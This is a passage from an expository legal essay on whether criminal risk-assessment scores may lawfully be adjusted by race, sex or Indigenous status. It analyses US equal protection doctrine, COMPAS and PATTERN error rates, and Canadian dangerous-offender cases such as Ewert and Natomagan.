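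The Court ruled 6–2 on the lawyers' performance, according to SCOTUSblog's *Buck v. Davis*, so it did not decide an equal protection claim, but its reasoning was broader. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "our law punishes people for what they do, not who they are", in a passage quoted by TheJournal.ie (2017), and that punishing someone for an immutable characteristic contradicts this principle. The Court also rejected Texas's argument that the sentence should stand because the defence had introduced the testimony, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Grants Relief to Texas Death Row Inmate Duane Buck*.

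The testimony about race was brief, but the Court thought even a small amount could do serious harm. According to the case summary at publicdefenders.us, one reason was that the testimony looked like "hard statistical evidence" from an expert on a question that was otherwise speculative. A risk score adjusted by race would look much the same to a judge.

*Buck* concerned a claim that raised a Black man's apparent risk, whereas a discount lowers it. But suppose a Black man and a white man have identical files and each scores an eight. If the judge treats the Black man's score as a six and leaves the white man's unchanged, the judge has concluded that the white man is more likely to reoffend, when race is the only difference between them. A prosecutor who said this in court would be making an argument very close to the one the justices condemned.

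A defender of the discount can reply that it corrects a measurement. On this view, police records exaggerate what Black people have done, and the correction doesn't imply that being white makes people dangerous. A well-supported estimate of label bias does differ from the *Buck* testimony, which relied on a stereotype of Black men as "violence prone".

However, accuracy can also require raising a score. If accuracy in predicting rearrest justified using race, a judge in Broward County would have to raise Black defendants' low COMPAS scores, which *Buck* seems to forbid outright. A state that allowed only reductions would need a reason besides accuracy. The evidence that race improves prediction is also weak, since adding race to the Broward model in Corbett-Davies and colleagues' study did not improve its ranking of defendants.

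### Meyn's case for deference to criminal justice institutions

Meyn makes the fullest argument that a race-based reduction could survive constitutional review. It starts from the observation that courts applying strict scrutiny have often demanded less of police forces and prisons than of universities and city contracting offices, because judges tend to defer to officials on public safety.

The main example is *Wittmer v. Peters* (1996). An Illinois prison boot camp, where about 68% of the inmates were Black, gave a lieutenant's job to a Black candidate over better-qualified white ones. Experts said that Black inmates were unlikely to accept the camp's drill-sergeant discipline unless some of those in authority were Black. A federal appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Richard Posner, upheld the appointment even though the prison had no direct data showing that the camp would otherwise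 fail and had not first tried a race-neutral alternative.

Meyn derives a compelling interest in public confidence from this and similar cases. Police and courts depend on people to report crimes and give evidence, and people who think the system is racially unfair are less willing to help. In a 2016 survey that Meyn cites, 84% of Black respondents thought the police treated Black people less fairly than white people. A county that removed the racial gap in risk scores would show that it took the complaint seriously.

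Meyn then argues that the "racial disparity cap", which subtracts the gap between group averages, is narrowly tailored:

- Race-neutral measures have not worked. Milwaukee County replaced its pretrial tool in 2015 with one that ignores education and neighbourhood, and racial disparities persisted. Removing more inputs can damage prediction; in one study from the 1980s, leaving out factors correlated with race cost between five and twelve percentage points of accuracy.
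- The subtraction is proportionate, because a county with a smaller gap makes a smaller adjustment. It may not change a defendant's risk category, and the judge still makes the decision.
- No white defendant's score goes up.
- The county recalculates the gap periodically and stops subtracting once it has closed.

Since Meyn published this argument in 2021, its claim of a compelling interest has weakened the most. Public confidence is not on the Court's list of compelling interests. Prison safety is the closest interest on it, but a sentencing hearing does not involve the kind of imminent danger the Court has in mind. It is doubtful that *Wittmer* itself would be decided the same way today, since the success of a boot camp is a looser aim than preventing a riot. Public confidence is also hard to measure, which was one of the Court's objections to the universities' goals.

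Even in 2021, the other cases gave the argument less support than they appeared to. Meyn relies on appeal court decisions from 1979, 1981 and 1988 that accepted race-conscious hiring or staffing in police and parole work. All three came before *City of Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.* (1989), in which a majority of the justices first applied strict scrutiny to a city's programme for minority businesses. They also involved officials' jobs, whereas a discount uses race to help decide an offender's punishment.

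Meyn's narrow-tailoring argument relies heavily on the university cases of 2003 and 2016, in which the Court approved a modest preference for minority applicants. Those decisions no longer offer much support after the Harvard ruling. *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003) also weighs against the argument, because the Court struck down an undergraduate admissions system that automatically gave minority applicants 20 points. Meyn distinguishes the case by arguing that the points often decided admission, while a judge can disregard a risk score. But subtracting a fixed number from every Black defendant's score is still mechanical, even if the judge can use the result freely.

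Meyn's county would stop when average scores were equal across races, and that end point is also open to challenge. The Court has long called racial balancing for its own sake unconstitutional, and a programme that ends only when the groups' averages match looks a lot like that. Meyn would answer that the gap measures discrimination, so closing it is a remedy. *Callais* is relevant again here, because Meyn's explanation of the gap includes poverty and neighbourhood violence that go back to the housing discrimination of the 1930s. The Court classes such lasting effects as societal discrimination, which cannot justify using race.

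Meyn's claim that the cap burdens nobody has held up better. The 2023 decision rested partly on universities having a limited number of places, so that helping one applicant hurts another. In sentencing, a shorter sentence for one man does not lengthen another's. Still, a court could find a burden in the unequal treatment itself. The white man with a score of eight may go to prison when a Black man with the same file does not, and he could trace the difference to his race.

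### Race-aware design that may not be discrimination

*Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that both sides apply affirmative action doctrine too early, before asking whether a particular use of race is discrimination at all. Strict scrutiny applies to racial classifications of individuals, and is not triggered by the fact alone that officials knew about a racial disparity and wanted to reduce it.

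Good legal authority supports the distinction. Texas guaranteed university places to the top tenth of every high school's graduates, knowing that this would admit more Black and Hispanic students because many schools were segregated, and the Court showed no concern about it. Justice Scalia, a consistent opponent of racial preferences, wrote in *Croson* that a state could favour small or new businesses to help people whom discrimination had kept out. Justice Kennedy thought school officials could consider neighbourhood demographics when choosing sites for new schools. In each example, the government considers race when choosing a general rule and then applies the same rule to everyone.

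A developer of risk tools can do something similar. Choosing what to predict is often the most important step. Researchers led by Ziad Obermeyer found that a health care algorithm used past medical spending to estimate patients' needs. Black patients received less care than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Predicting chronic illness instead was about as accurate and greatly reduced the disparity. A developer worried about drug policing could predict violent offences instead of all arrests, or drop an unreliable input. The reason would be partly racial, but two men of different races with the same file would get the same score.

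According to the article, however, changing people's scores by race so that groups get proportional results would probably violate discrimination law. Meyn's cap fits that description almost exactly. A judge who discounts a score may not be aiming at any particular proportion, but the discount still applies a racial classification directly to the person being sentenced.

Some methods fall in between, such as using race to estimate the weights but withholding it when scoring new defendants, as in one of the versions that Skeem and Lowenkamp tested. The article describes the legality of such methods as uncertain, and argues that they are easier to defend when the developer can explain why an input was unfair than when a computer adjusts the formula until a gap disappears. It also defends some tools that use race when scoring a new person, such as one that gives unstable housing a different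 weight for each group. Different weights would help some white defendants and hurt others, so the tool would not consistently favour one race.

A white defendant also cannot easily prove causation by showing what his score would have been if the developer had ignored race. Developers choose among many datasets, inputs and methods, and equally accurate tools can give the same person different scores. This difficulty may protect a complex tool from some challenges, but it does not protect a judge's decision to discount a finished score. The original score is already in the pre-sentence report, so anyone can see how much the judge took off.

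The article appeared before the Harvard decision, but its central distinction still seems to hold. In *Callais*, the Supreme Court repeated that a state may draw districts for partisan advantage even if it is "conscious" that the most loyal Democrats are Black, so knowing about race is still permissible. But the Court also held that challengers to a map can no longer rely on alternative maps drawn with race as a criterion, and it described almost any role for race in government decisions as a departure from the Constitution's general rule. A tool that gives the same fact different weights according to race looks harder to defend now than when the article came out. Cleaning the data and choosing a better outcome to predict remain the safest options.

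### Race-norming and adjusted IQ scores

American law has dealt with group adjustments of test results in two other settings. In the 1980s the US Employment Service, which referred people to employers, reported applicants' aptitude test results as percentiles within their own racial group. A Black applicant at the 40th percentile of all applicants might be at the 60th among Black applicants, and the employer would see the second figure. People called this race-norming. Supporters worried that the test predicted job performance only modestly and that unadjusted results would screen out many Black applicants who could do the work.

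In 1991, Congress banned employers from adjusting scores on employment tests by race or using different cut-off scores for different races. Scholars have proposed the same two techniques for risk scores. The ban applies even when the employer means to help a disadvantaged group. It shows that lawmakers considered these techniques and rejected them in a setting where the harm to minority applicants was serious and the test was far from perfect.

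The ban does not cover judges, and *Race-Aware Algorithms* notes that it may not even cover hiring algorithms that use past records instead of test answers. Hiring also differs from sentencing because job applicants compete for a limited number of posts, so raising one person's rank lowers another's. There is also stronger reason to suspect that someone else's bias has distorted a defendant's score, because that score depends on arrests that police officers chose to make, whereas an applicant produces his own test answers.

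The other practice is raising defendants' IQ scores in death penalty cases. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court prohibited the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, and an IQ of about 70 or below is usually part of the diagnosis. Some prosecution experts have argued that IQ tests underestimate the intelligence of Black and Hispanic people because of culture or poverty, and have raised defendants' scores to compensate. If a man scores 68 and the expert adds ten points, his new score of 78 may make him eligible for execution. California prohibited such adjustments by statute in 2020.

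The expert's reasoning closely resembles that behind a flat discount. Because a test is said to be unfair to a group, the expert changes a member's score by a set amount without showing that the test was wrong about him. The premise sounds sympathetic to minorities, yet acting on it can lead to a defendant's execution. This illustrates why the Court in *Adarand* would not relax its scrutiny of classifications that officials describe as benign.

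The adjustment may also hide a real impairment. Poverty and poor schooling can harm a child's development, so a low score may be correct even when disadvantage caused it. Meyn's cap has the same weakness when discrimination has increased a person's actual risk of offending.

The comparison is imperfect because raising a minority defendant's IQ score exposes him to a harsher punishment, whereas lowering his risk score protects him from one. Someone who thinks the state should take more care to avoid excessive punishment than excessive leniency can consistently oppose the first adjustment and support the second. Under equal protection law, this difference does not justify a more lenient test, although a court might give it some weight in deciding whether a particular remedy was narrowly tailored.

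## Adjusting scores by sex

Developers and corrections departments openly score men and women differently, but almost none now score people differently by race. They adjust for sex because women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a formula that ignores sex tends to overstate women's risk. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Loomis*, but some scholars think the practice is unconstitutional.

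### How tools take sex into account

The simplest method is to make sex an input. The tool adds points for being male, so a man always scores higher than a woman whose other answers are the same.

A second method uses separate norms. The tool calculates everyone's raw score with the same formula, then ranks each person against others of the same sex, as Michigan's version of COMPAS does. This can mislead a judge, because if women's raw scores are generally lower than men's, a rank of seven indicates less risk for a woman than for a man. Separate norms make the score more accurate only for a reader who knows what each rank means for each sex.

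A developer can also build separate models for men and women. The federal prison system's tool, PATTERN, has four models, which predict general and violent reoffending separately for each sex. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), a score of 39 on the general scale puts a woman at medium risk and a man at low risk. PATTERN affects how much time off prisoners can earn, not their original sentences. COMPAS's developer also offers a version for women, but ProPublica noted that Broward County did not use it.

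Finally, a judge can use a sex-neutral score but interpret it differently for women. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention anecdotal reports that some judges already do this in pretrial cases.

### The error in women's scores

In Broward County, fewer than 50% of women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five, and that this two-point difference held across the scale.

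Downey (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, calculated error rates by sex from ProPublica's data, again counting medium and high scores as high risk.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 5,819 | 1,395 |
| Base rate | 47% | 36% |
| False positive rate | 32% | 32% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 39% |
| Positive predictive value | 64% | 51% |

This reverses the pattern for race, where the predictive values were similar and the error rates differed. COMPAS therefore passes ProPublica's test of fairness for sex and fails its developer's. (The cutoff mistake in ProPublica's data probably makes the base rates and predictive values in this table too high as well.)

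COMPAS scores were miscalibrated for women, overstating their risk, but they ranked people about equally well within each sex. Subtracting points from women's scores is therefore the right kind of correction. Downey puts the error at one to two points, so a judge in Broward who treated a woman's score of seven as a five would have been roughly right.

Fully correcting the scores would also mean raising men's, but only slightly. Of all the people labelled high risk, 61% reoffended. Applying that figure to everyone with the label overstates women's risk by about ten percentage points and understates men's by about two. The error is smaller for men because they made up four-fifths of the defendants. Lowering only women's scores would remove most of the error.

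A court that wanted the high-risk label to have the same predictive value for both sexes would need an adjustment larger than two points. Downey calculated cut points of about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women. With those cut points, the false positive rate would be 39% for men and 9% for women, and the tool would miss 74% of the women who reoffended. The difference between the cut points exceeds two points partly because predictive value is an average over everyone above the cut point, while a two-point shift matches women at the cut point with men of the same risk.

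The same problem appears outside Broward. Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp studied 14,310 federal offenders whom officers had assessed with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which leaves sex out. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises the results. Among people with scores of 10 to 12, which the tool calls moderate risk, 37% of women and 52% of men reoffended. At the same score, men were 1.53 times as likely as women to be arrested for any crime and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent one. *Comparing meters to yards*, which uses records of 241,596 young people in ten states, also describes supposedly gender-neutral tools as often rating girls too high.

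Melissa Hamilton, who found the same problem in the Broward data, suggests two causes in Research Outreach's *Justice served?* (2019). The developers trained COMPAS mostly on men, and they left out factors that may be especially relevant to women's offending, such as trauma, sexual victimisation and parental stress. If Hamilton is right, better information about each defendant could replace some of the adjustment by sex.

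### The Wisconsin ruling on sex

Eric Loomis argued that COMPAS violated his right to due process by taking his sex into account. He relied on *State v. Harris* (2010), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court had recognised a right not to be sentenced on the basis of gender.

The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS accounted for sex, because its method was secret. Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor. The state said it assessed everyone the same way and then compared each person with a norm group of the same sex. Loomis objected to considering sex in either way, according to the opinion at FindLaw. The state replied that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a gender-neutral tool would be inaccurate for both.

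The court sided with the state. It found that using gender "promotes accuracy", which benefits both defendants and the justice system, and that this purpose is not discriminatory. It also held that Loomis had not proved that the judge relied on gender in sentencing him.

The court never settled how COMPAS used sex, although whether Loomis was harmed depends on it. Adding points for being male would have raised his score. Ranking him only against other men would probably have lowered it, because men tend to have longer criminal records than women, so the same record ranks lower among men than among both sexes combined.

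The court's use of *Harris* is also questionable. The judge in that case had criticised Harris for being unemployed while his child's mother worked, and Harris said this penalised him for being a man who stayed at home. The supreme court upheld the sentence because the criticism rested on facts about Harris himself, who was not his daughter's main carer. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the "factual basis" was a statistic about men in general.

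Loomis cited an equal protection case, *Craig v. Boren* (1976), but did not bring an equal protection claim. The court noted this and decided only the due process question, so *Loomis* does not establish that sex-specific scores satisfy the Equal Protection Clause.

### Starr's equal protection argument

The law professor Sonja Starr argues that they do not. *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (Starr, 2013) starts from the test that courts apply when government treats men and women differently, usually called intermediate scrutiny. The government must show that the classification serves an important objective and is substantially related to achieving it. The Supreme Court has also demanded an "exceedingly persuasive justification".

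Starr's main point is that the Court has repeatedly refused to accept a generalisation about men and women as that justification, even when it is true. *Craig* concerned an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The Court struck the law down even though the state had evidence that police arrested 2% of young men for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of young women.

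In the 1970s the Court also rejected benefit rules that presumed wives depended on their husbands' income, though most did. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), it assumed that most women would not choose the Virginia Military Institute's harsh training, but still ordered the institute to admit women. Starr concludes that the Constitution forbids inferring an individual's tendencies from statistics about his or her sex, whether the inference would count against a man or in favour of a woman.

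A risk tool that uses sex as an input normally adds the same amount to every man's score, even for types of offence where women may be just as likely to reoffend. Starr gives drug crime as a possible example, because some medical research suggests that women are more vulnerable to addiction and relapse.

Starr also points out that judges themselves are not supposed to base a sentence on gender. Modern courts have consistently held this, and the federal sentencing guidelines forbid considering gender. Yet the draft revision of the Model Penal Code, an influential model for state criminal law, recommended that risk tools include gender but not race, without explaining why using gender was constitutional.

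### The reply from accuracy

Defenders of sex-specific scores say that ignoring sex is unfair to women because men's higher risk then raises women's scores. Monahan has argued that using gender in civil commitment survives intermediate scrutiny because the difference in risk is real and the state's interests are substantial.

Starr answers that Oklahoma could have made much the same argument in *Craig*. Raising the drinking age for everyone would have restricted young women because of a danger that came almost entirely from young men, but the Court still rejected the distinction by sex.

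Oklahoma's law applied to every young man although 98% of them had no such arrest, and the Virginia institute excluded every woman regardless of ability. A risk score, by contrast, uses sex as one fact among several, and the judge can disregard the result. The difference in risk between men and women was also larger in the federal study, at 15 percentage points for the moderate group compared with less than two in *Craig*, although the ratio was far higher in *Craig*.

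The hardest precedent for defenders is *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), because it involved an actuarial calculation. Women live longer on average, so the city charged female employees more for their pensions. Nobody disputed the statistics, but the Court held that a true generalisation about a class did not justify charging an individual woman more when it might not apply to her. The Court was interpreting an employment statute, so the ruling does not bind a sentencing court, but its reasoning is very close to Starr's.

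Starr also doubted that variables such as gender improved prediction more than trivially. The federal study, published three years later, weakens this claim for sex. Women are a small share of defendants, so including sex may barely change a tool's overall accuracy while correcting a large error in women's scores.

Starr calls the instruments "almost surely unconstitutional". That seems too confident for sex alone, since intermediate scrutiny could allow the use of a well-measured difference between the sexes, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on a risk score. But the Court's precedents are less favorable than the Wisconsin court's decision to the argument that including sex makes scores more accurate.

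### Whether sex-specific scores support race-specific ones

Adjusting a COMPAS score for sex differs from adjusting it for race in law, evidence and history. Even so, it may seem inconsistent to let a judge lower a woman's score because COMPAS overstates women's risk but forbid the same correction for a Black defendant.

The clearest difference between adjusting for sex and adjusting for race is the legal standard. Sex classifications receive intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important objective, and a state can plausibly argue that accurate sentencing is one. Racial classifications receive strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest, and accurate sentencing is not among the few the Supreme Court has recognized. The Wisconsin court's reasoning does not distinguish sex from race. The court had said in *Harris* that both are improper factors at sentencing, and its argument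 that accuracy is not a discriminatory purpose would apply equally to race. *Buck* makes it very unlikely that a court would extend the argument to race.

The evidence for an adjustment is also stronger for sex than for race. In Broward, COMPAS overstated the risk of rearrest for women but not for Black defendants. On the federal assessment, a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for Black and white people, but not for men and women. The case for lowering Black defendants' scores therefore relies mostly on label bias, which is harder to measure. Label bias could affect the comparison by sex too. If police arrest women less readily than men for the same conduct, rearrests exaggerate the gap in offending. But the gap in rearrests is widest for violent crime, where police have less discretion.

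PATTERN is an exception because it overpredicts reoffending for some racial groups. The National Institute of Justice reports that Black, Hispanic and Asian people were less likely to reoffend than white people with the same general score. Anyone who accepts separate models for men and women solely because they are more accurate would also have to consider separate models by race for PATTERN.

The history of discrimination can be used to argue either for treating race with more suspicion than sex or for adjusting scores by race. Starr notes that judges openly considered both sex and race at sentencing until recent decades, and that some parole boards' tools included race as late as the 1970s. Sex-specific scores mainly disadvantage men, whom the law has not generally treated as inferior. Race-specific scores could disadvantage Black defendants by officially endorsing an old stereotype that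 they are dangerous, which is a good reason to be more suspicious of race as a predictor. But someone who wants to lower Black defendants' scores can cite the same history, since discrimination may have distorted their records in a way that it has not distorted women's. Supreme Court doctrine reflects the first argument and leaves little room for the second.

The US Justice Department has kept PATTERN's separate models for men and women while looking for ways to reduce its racial errors. It reduced the tool's racial impact by changing the cut points between risk levels, without setting different ones for each race. In 2023 the federal prison system began working with researchers at Berkeley to measure reconviction instead of rearrest, which might prevent some of the overprediction.

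## Canadian courts and the risk scores of Indigenous offenders

Strict scrutiny would probably stop an American judge from giving a risk score less weight because of the defendant's race. Canadian law gives judges more room to do so. Parliament has told judges to pay particular attention to the circumstances of Indigenous offenders, and in 2022 an appeal court gave less weight to a man's risk scores partly because he was Indigenous. The court then replaced his 20-year sentence with an indeterminate one.

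### The Gladue principles

Section 718.2(e) of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) requires judges to consider every reasonable alternative to imprisonment for all offenders, "with particular attention to the circumstances of Aboriginal offenders". The Supreme Court of Canada first interpreted this provision in *R v Gladue* (1999), and lawyers call the resulting approach the Gladue principles. Nussbaum explains that a judge has to ask whether systemic injustice makes the offender less blameworthy, and which procedures and sanctions would suit the offender's Indigenous heritage. These injustices include the residential school system, land dispossession and unequal access to education and work.

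In *R. v. Ipeelee* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada described section 718.2(e) as a remedy for the high number of Indigenous people in prison. The court said that the provision calls for a different method of analysis but "does not create a race-based discount on sentencing". Judges may take the general history as known, but details about the offender have to come from the lawyers and the pre-sentence report. The offender does not have to prove that this background caused the crime. The Saskatchewan Court of Appeal said in *R. v. Jimmy* (2023) that judges must use the same approach for serious violence, even when the offence calls for prison.

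None of this changes how accurate a risk score is. A judge can find a man less to blame because of his childhood and still believe he is likely to attack someone.

### Dangerous offender hearings

That conflict is sharpest in dangerous offender hearings, where a judge can order indeterminate detention. After a conviction for a serious violent or sexual offence, the prosecution can ask the court to send the offender to experts for an assessment of up to 60 days. The experts' report usually includes risk scores. The judge then decides whether the offender meets the legal test for dangerousness. The Supreme Court of Canada has said this test requires a high likelihood of harmful reoffending and "intractable" conduct, meaning conduct the offender cannot overcome.

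If the offender meets the test, the judge can impose an indeterminate sentence, an ordinary sentence, or a prison term of at least two years followed by up to ten years of supervision. Under the *Criminal Code*, the judge must impose the indeterminate sentence unless the evidence supports "a reasonable expectation" that a lesser measure will adequately protect the public from murder or another serious personal injury offence.

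This default limits what a discount can achieve. If a score implies a 70% chance of a new violent offence, and a judge who distrusts the tool treats the chance as 50%, the judge would still struggle to find that a fixed sentence protects the public. Ignoring the score would not help much either, because the lack of an estimate is not evidence that the offender will be safe to release. Doubts about a tool help the defence more at the earlier stage, where the prosecution usually has to prove dangerousness, than when the judge is choosing the sentence and uncertainty counts against the offender.

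### Ewert and the prison service's duty of accuracy

The leading decision on risk tools and Indigenous people, the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), concerned prisons rather than sentencing. Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. He was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder and had spent more than 30 years in federal custody. He challenged five tools used by the Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons:

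- the Hare Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which tests for psychopathy but which staff also use to assess the risk of reoffending
- the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide, which assess the risk of violent reoffending
- the Static-99, which estimates the probability of sexual and violent reoffending
- the Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender, which assesses the risk of sexual reoffending and which staff use in connection with treatment.

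Some of these scores had influenced Ewert's security classification, the refusal of escorted absences and the decision whether to recommend parole. He argued that developers had built and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and that no research confirmed they worked for Indigenous people.

His expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools probably worked differently for Indigenous people to some degree. Hart could not say how large the difference was, and thought it might be tolerable or "profound and intolerable". A 2013 study had suggested that the psychopathy checklist predicted reoffending by Indigenous offenders, but Hart discounted it, partly because of its small sample. The government's expert testified that all the tools were valid, but the trial judge found that evidence of little use.

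The prison service had known about the concern since 2000, when Ewert first complained. It told him it would get an opinion from an independent body but did not. It had researched some other tools and stopped using them on Indigenous inmates, so it could have done similar work on these five.

The statute requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible. Seven of the nine judges held that the service had broken this law. They rejected the government's argument that the duty was only to keep good records, which would make a file accurate if it correctly reported a score of 25, even if the score predicted nothing. The two dissenters thought "information" meant facts such as age and criminal record, not the validity of a test.

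Ewert only had to show that the service had good reason to doubt the tools and had done nothing to check them, not that his scores were wrong. Iowa's rule is nearly the opposite, because a defendant who objects to a risk assessment there must produce evidence that it is unsound. The difference comes from the Canadian statute, which places the duty on the institution that uses the tool.

Justice Wagner, writing for the majority, relied on a second part of the same statute, which requires prison policies to respect cultural differences and respond to the special needs of Indigenous people. He read this as an instruction to pursue equality in results, and quoted an earlier decision's statement that "identical treatment may frequently produce serious inequality". Officials therefore had to stop assuming that treating every offender the same way is fair.

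To keep using the tools, the service had to find out how well they worked for Indigenous inmates. Depending on the results, it might have to stop using them for this group or change how it used them, so that Indigenous inmates were not at a disadvantage. Changing their use for one group would be a group-conditional adjustment, which an American court would treat as suspect. Wagner presented it as something the law might require.

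But the court rejected Ewert's claims under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the country's constitutional bill of rights. To show that the tools limited his liberty arbitrarily, he had to prove that using them on Indigenous people had no rational connection to predicting risk, and Hart's evidence did not prove this. His equality claim failed because he had not shown that the tools overestimated Indigenous inmates' risk. Wagner pointed out that a culturally biased tool might also underestimate risk and so endanger the public. The ruling did not cancel any decision about Ewert, who would have to challenge each one separately.

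The duty of accuracy binds the prison service, not sentencing judges, but judges soon had to deal with the same doubts about the tools.

### Natomagan

Ashton Natomagan grabbed a woman from behind, choked her unconscious, held her at knifepoint and sexually assaulted her, according to the case summary in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ashton Dennis Natomagan v. His Majesty the King*. The state had placed his mother and older brothers in a residential school. He grew up with racism and violence and was sexually abused as a child.

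In 2019 the sentencing judge, Justice Clackson, found Natomagan to be a dangerous offender. Clackson accepted that risk tools can overstate the risk of Indigenous offenders, but noted that the tools still had predictive value and that all of them rated Natomagan as high risk. He nevertheless chose a fixed sentence of 20 years, less time already served, followed by ten years of supervision.

Clackson had several reasons. Natomagan might become less dangerous before his release, as offenders tend to with age, and his history made him less blameworthy. An expert thought Natomagan would benefit from a long programme led by Indigenous Elders in a remote area. No such programme existed and Clackson could not order one, but he thought governments might create something like it during the sentence. He also reasoned that non-Indigenous Canadians "had a hand in creating this risk" and could reasonably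 accept some of it.

The prosecution appealed. The Alberta Court of Appeal held that Clackson had applied the wrong test, because a judge may not expose the public to a risk on the ground that society helped create it. The judges added that nothing suggested the risk would fall only on non-Indigenous people. This is a strong answer to Clackson's last point, since a future victim might well be an Indigenous woman who had no part in Canada's mistreatment of Natomagan.

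The court then examined the tools in a passage that Silver's *If Not Now, When?* describes in detail. The tools count factors such as an unstable childhood, drug and alcohol abuse, employment and the number of convictions, and give the percentage of past offenders with a similar score who reoffended. Indigenous offenders have more of these factors. Heavier policing and charging also give them longer records and make them more likely to appear as reoffenders in the data. Nobody had measured or corrected for these effects. The court concluded that the tools were "prone to overestimating the risk posed by Indigenous offenders".

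The court allowed judges to keep using risk scores, but required them to look at the evidence on how discrimination affects a score and minimise that effect. It therefore gave Natomagan's assessments less weight, while accepting that they had some value. Its reasons were partly the general position of Indigenous offenders and partly Natomagan's own life, in which it found that discrimination had been "concrete and influential".

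Even with the reduction, the court found Natomagan's risk intractable because of the brutality of his sexual offences, the increasing planning behind them, and older evidence of attitudes that supported sexual offending. He had refused interviews with the prosecution's experts, so the judges had no current information on whether he had changed, and they imposed an indeterminate sentence. Natomagan asked the Supreme Court of Canada to consider whether racially biased assessments could justify a fixed sentence, but it declined to hear the case in March 2023.

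Silver criticises the result because the court's recognition of racism did nothing for the person affected. She argues that if the tools are as flawed as the court said, judges might exclude their results instead of giving them less weight. She also proposes amending the *Criminal Code* to warn judges about the tools and allow assessments better suited to Indigenous people. But excluding the scores would probably not have changed Natomagan's sentence, because the court could rely on his offences and he had offered little evidence that a fixed sentence would be safe.

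The court also failed to distinguish between two errors, weak prediction and scores inflated by heavy policing. Experts at the original hearing had agreed that the tools were "somewhat less reliable" for Indigenous offenders. Giving a score less weight is a suitable response to weak prediction, but it corrects inflated scores only by chance, and the court never said how large either error was.

### Appeals after Natomagan

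Michel Bouvier, a Métis man with Cree roots, had a four-decade record of violence. His latest convictions included two sexual assaults on a 15-year-old Indigenous girl. At his dangerous offender hearing in 2021, Judge Shaigec accepted that risk assessment tools predicted less accurately for Indigenous offenders, and that Bouvier's difficult life had raised some of his scores. Shaigec used the scores anyway, because the experts had chosen tools that researchers had tested on Indigenous Canadians or developed in a prison with many Indigenous inmates.

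When deciding whether Bouvier's past showed a pattern of dangerous behaviour, Shaigec also left out childhood misconduct, petty crimes that may have come to light through over-policing, and breaches of bail conditions that in effect punished Bouvier for his alcohol addiction. That left decades of physical and sexual violence. This method is better than reducing a score by some unstated amount, because it removes only the facts that discrimination has probably distorted.

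On appeal, Bouvier argued that Shaigec had treated tools that had not been validated for Indigenous people as nearly decisive (Law360 Canada, *SENTENCING*, 2025). The Alberta Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal, finding that Shaigec had examined what the evidence of risk measured and how, as *Natomagan* requires (Hill, *Alberta Court of Appeal tasked with measuring manageable vs. unmanageable risk*, 2025). No expert had contradicted the view that nobody could safely manage Bouvier's risk in the community, and his progress in treatment since the hearing was not enough to change that view.

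The Saskatchewan Court of Appeal reached a similar result in *R v Sewap* (2025), described in *Indeterminate sentence upheld despite Gladue appeal* (Hill, 2026). Myles Sewap had helped plan a group attack that nearly killed another prisoner. He had 37 convictions, nine of them for violence. He also had fetal alcohol spectrum disorder, a disability caused by exposure to alcohol before birth, and read and wrote at about the level of a seven-year-old.

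A court-appointed psychiatrist used validated tools and placed Sewap among the offenders most likely to commit further violence. The defence's psychologist agreed that his risk was extremely high. The parties disagreed about whether anyone could reduce it. Sewap's lawyers said he was untreated rather than untreatable, because no programme had suited his disability. The defence psychologist thought highly specialised support might eventually work, but conceded that this was speculative.

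The sentencing judge held that such uncertainty required an indeterminate sentence. The appeal court agreed. It said a judge who fails to apply the Gladue principles when sentencing a dangerous offender makes a legal error, but that applying them does not guarantee a shorter sentence.

Indigenous offenders have had better outcomes in court when the evidence on treatment was stronger. In *R v Keenatch* (2019), a Saskatchewan judge heard that a man's risk of violence was moderate to high. The prison service had not adapted its programmes to his partial fetal alcohol syndrome, and waiting lists and prison rules had kept him out of other programmes. He had started a programme and wanted to continue. The judge found that his violence was not intractable and sentenced him to 30 months in prison and six years of supervision.

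In *R v Ross* (2022), an appeal court replaced an indeterminate sentence, partly because the sentencing judge had not considered how culturally appropriate programmes might reduce the offender's risk, according to Law360 Canada's *Judgment reads 'like a novel,' highlights Appeal Court's sensitivity, sound judgment*. An expert had also said that Ross might not reoffend by the time he turned 60. In both cases, the offender's Indigenous background helped him because it informed the evidence about how the state could manage his risk. Neither judge had to find that a score was too high by a specific amount.

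### Research on how well the tools predict

Many critics say risk tools overestimate Indigenous people's risk. The Yellowhead Institute (2024), an Indigenous-led research centre, treats overestimation as a known problem. Barmaki (2023), in *Risky Justice of the Law*, partly blames the tools for the high number of Indigenous people in federal prisons. Research since *Ewert* gives the claim of overestimation less support than one might expect.

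Nussbaum concludes that this research has shown the tools in *Ewert* to be valid for Indigenous people, and cites two studies of tools for sexual offending. In 2020 Seung Lee, Karl Hanson and Julie Blais found that the Static-99R, a version of the Static-99 with a revised age item, predicted sexual reoffending about equally well for Indigenous and white men in Canada. They did not support continued use of a related tool, the Static-2002R, without more research. The studies are therefore good evidence for some tools, but they do not settle whether the psychopathy checklist or the two appraisal guides are valid for Indigenous people.

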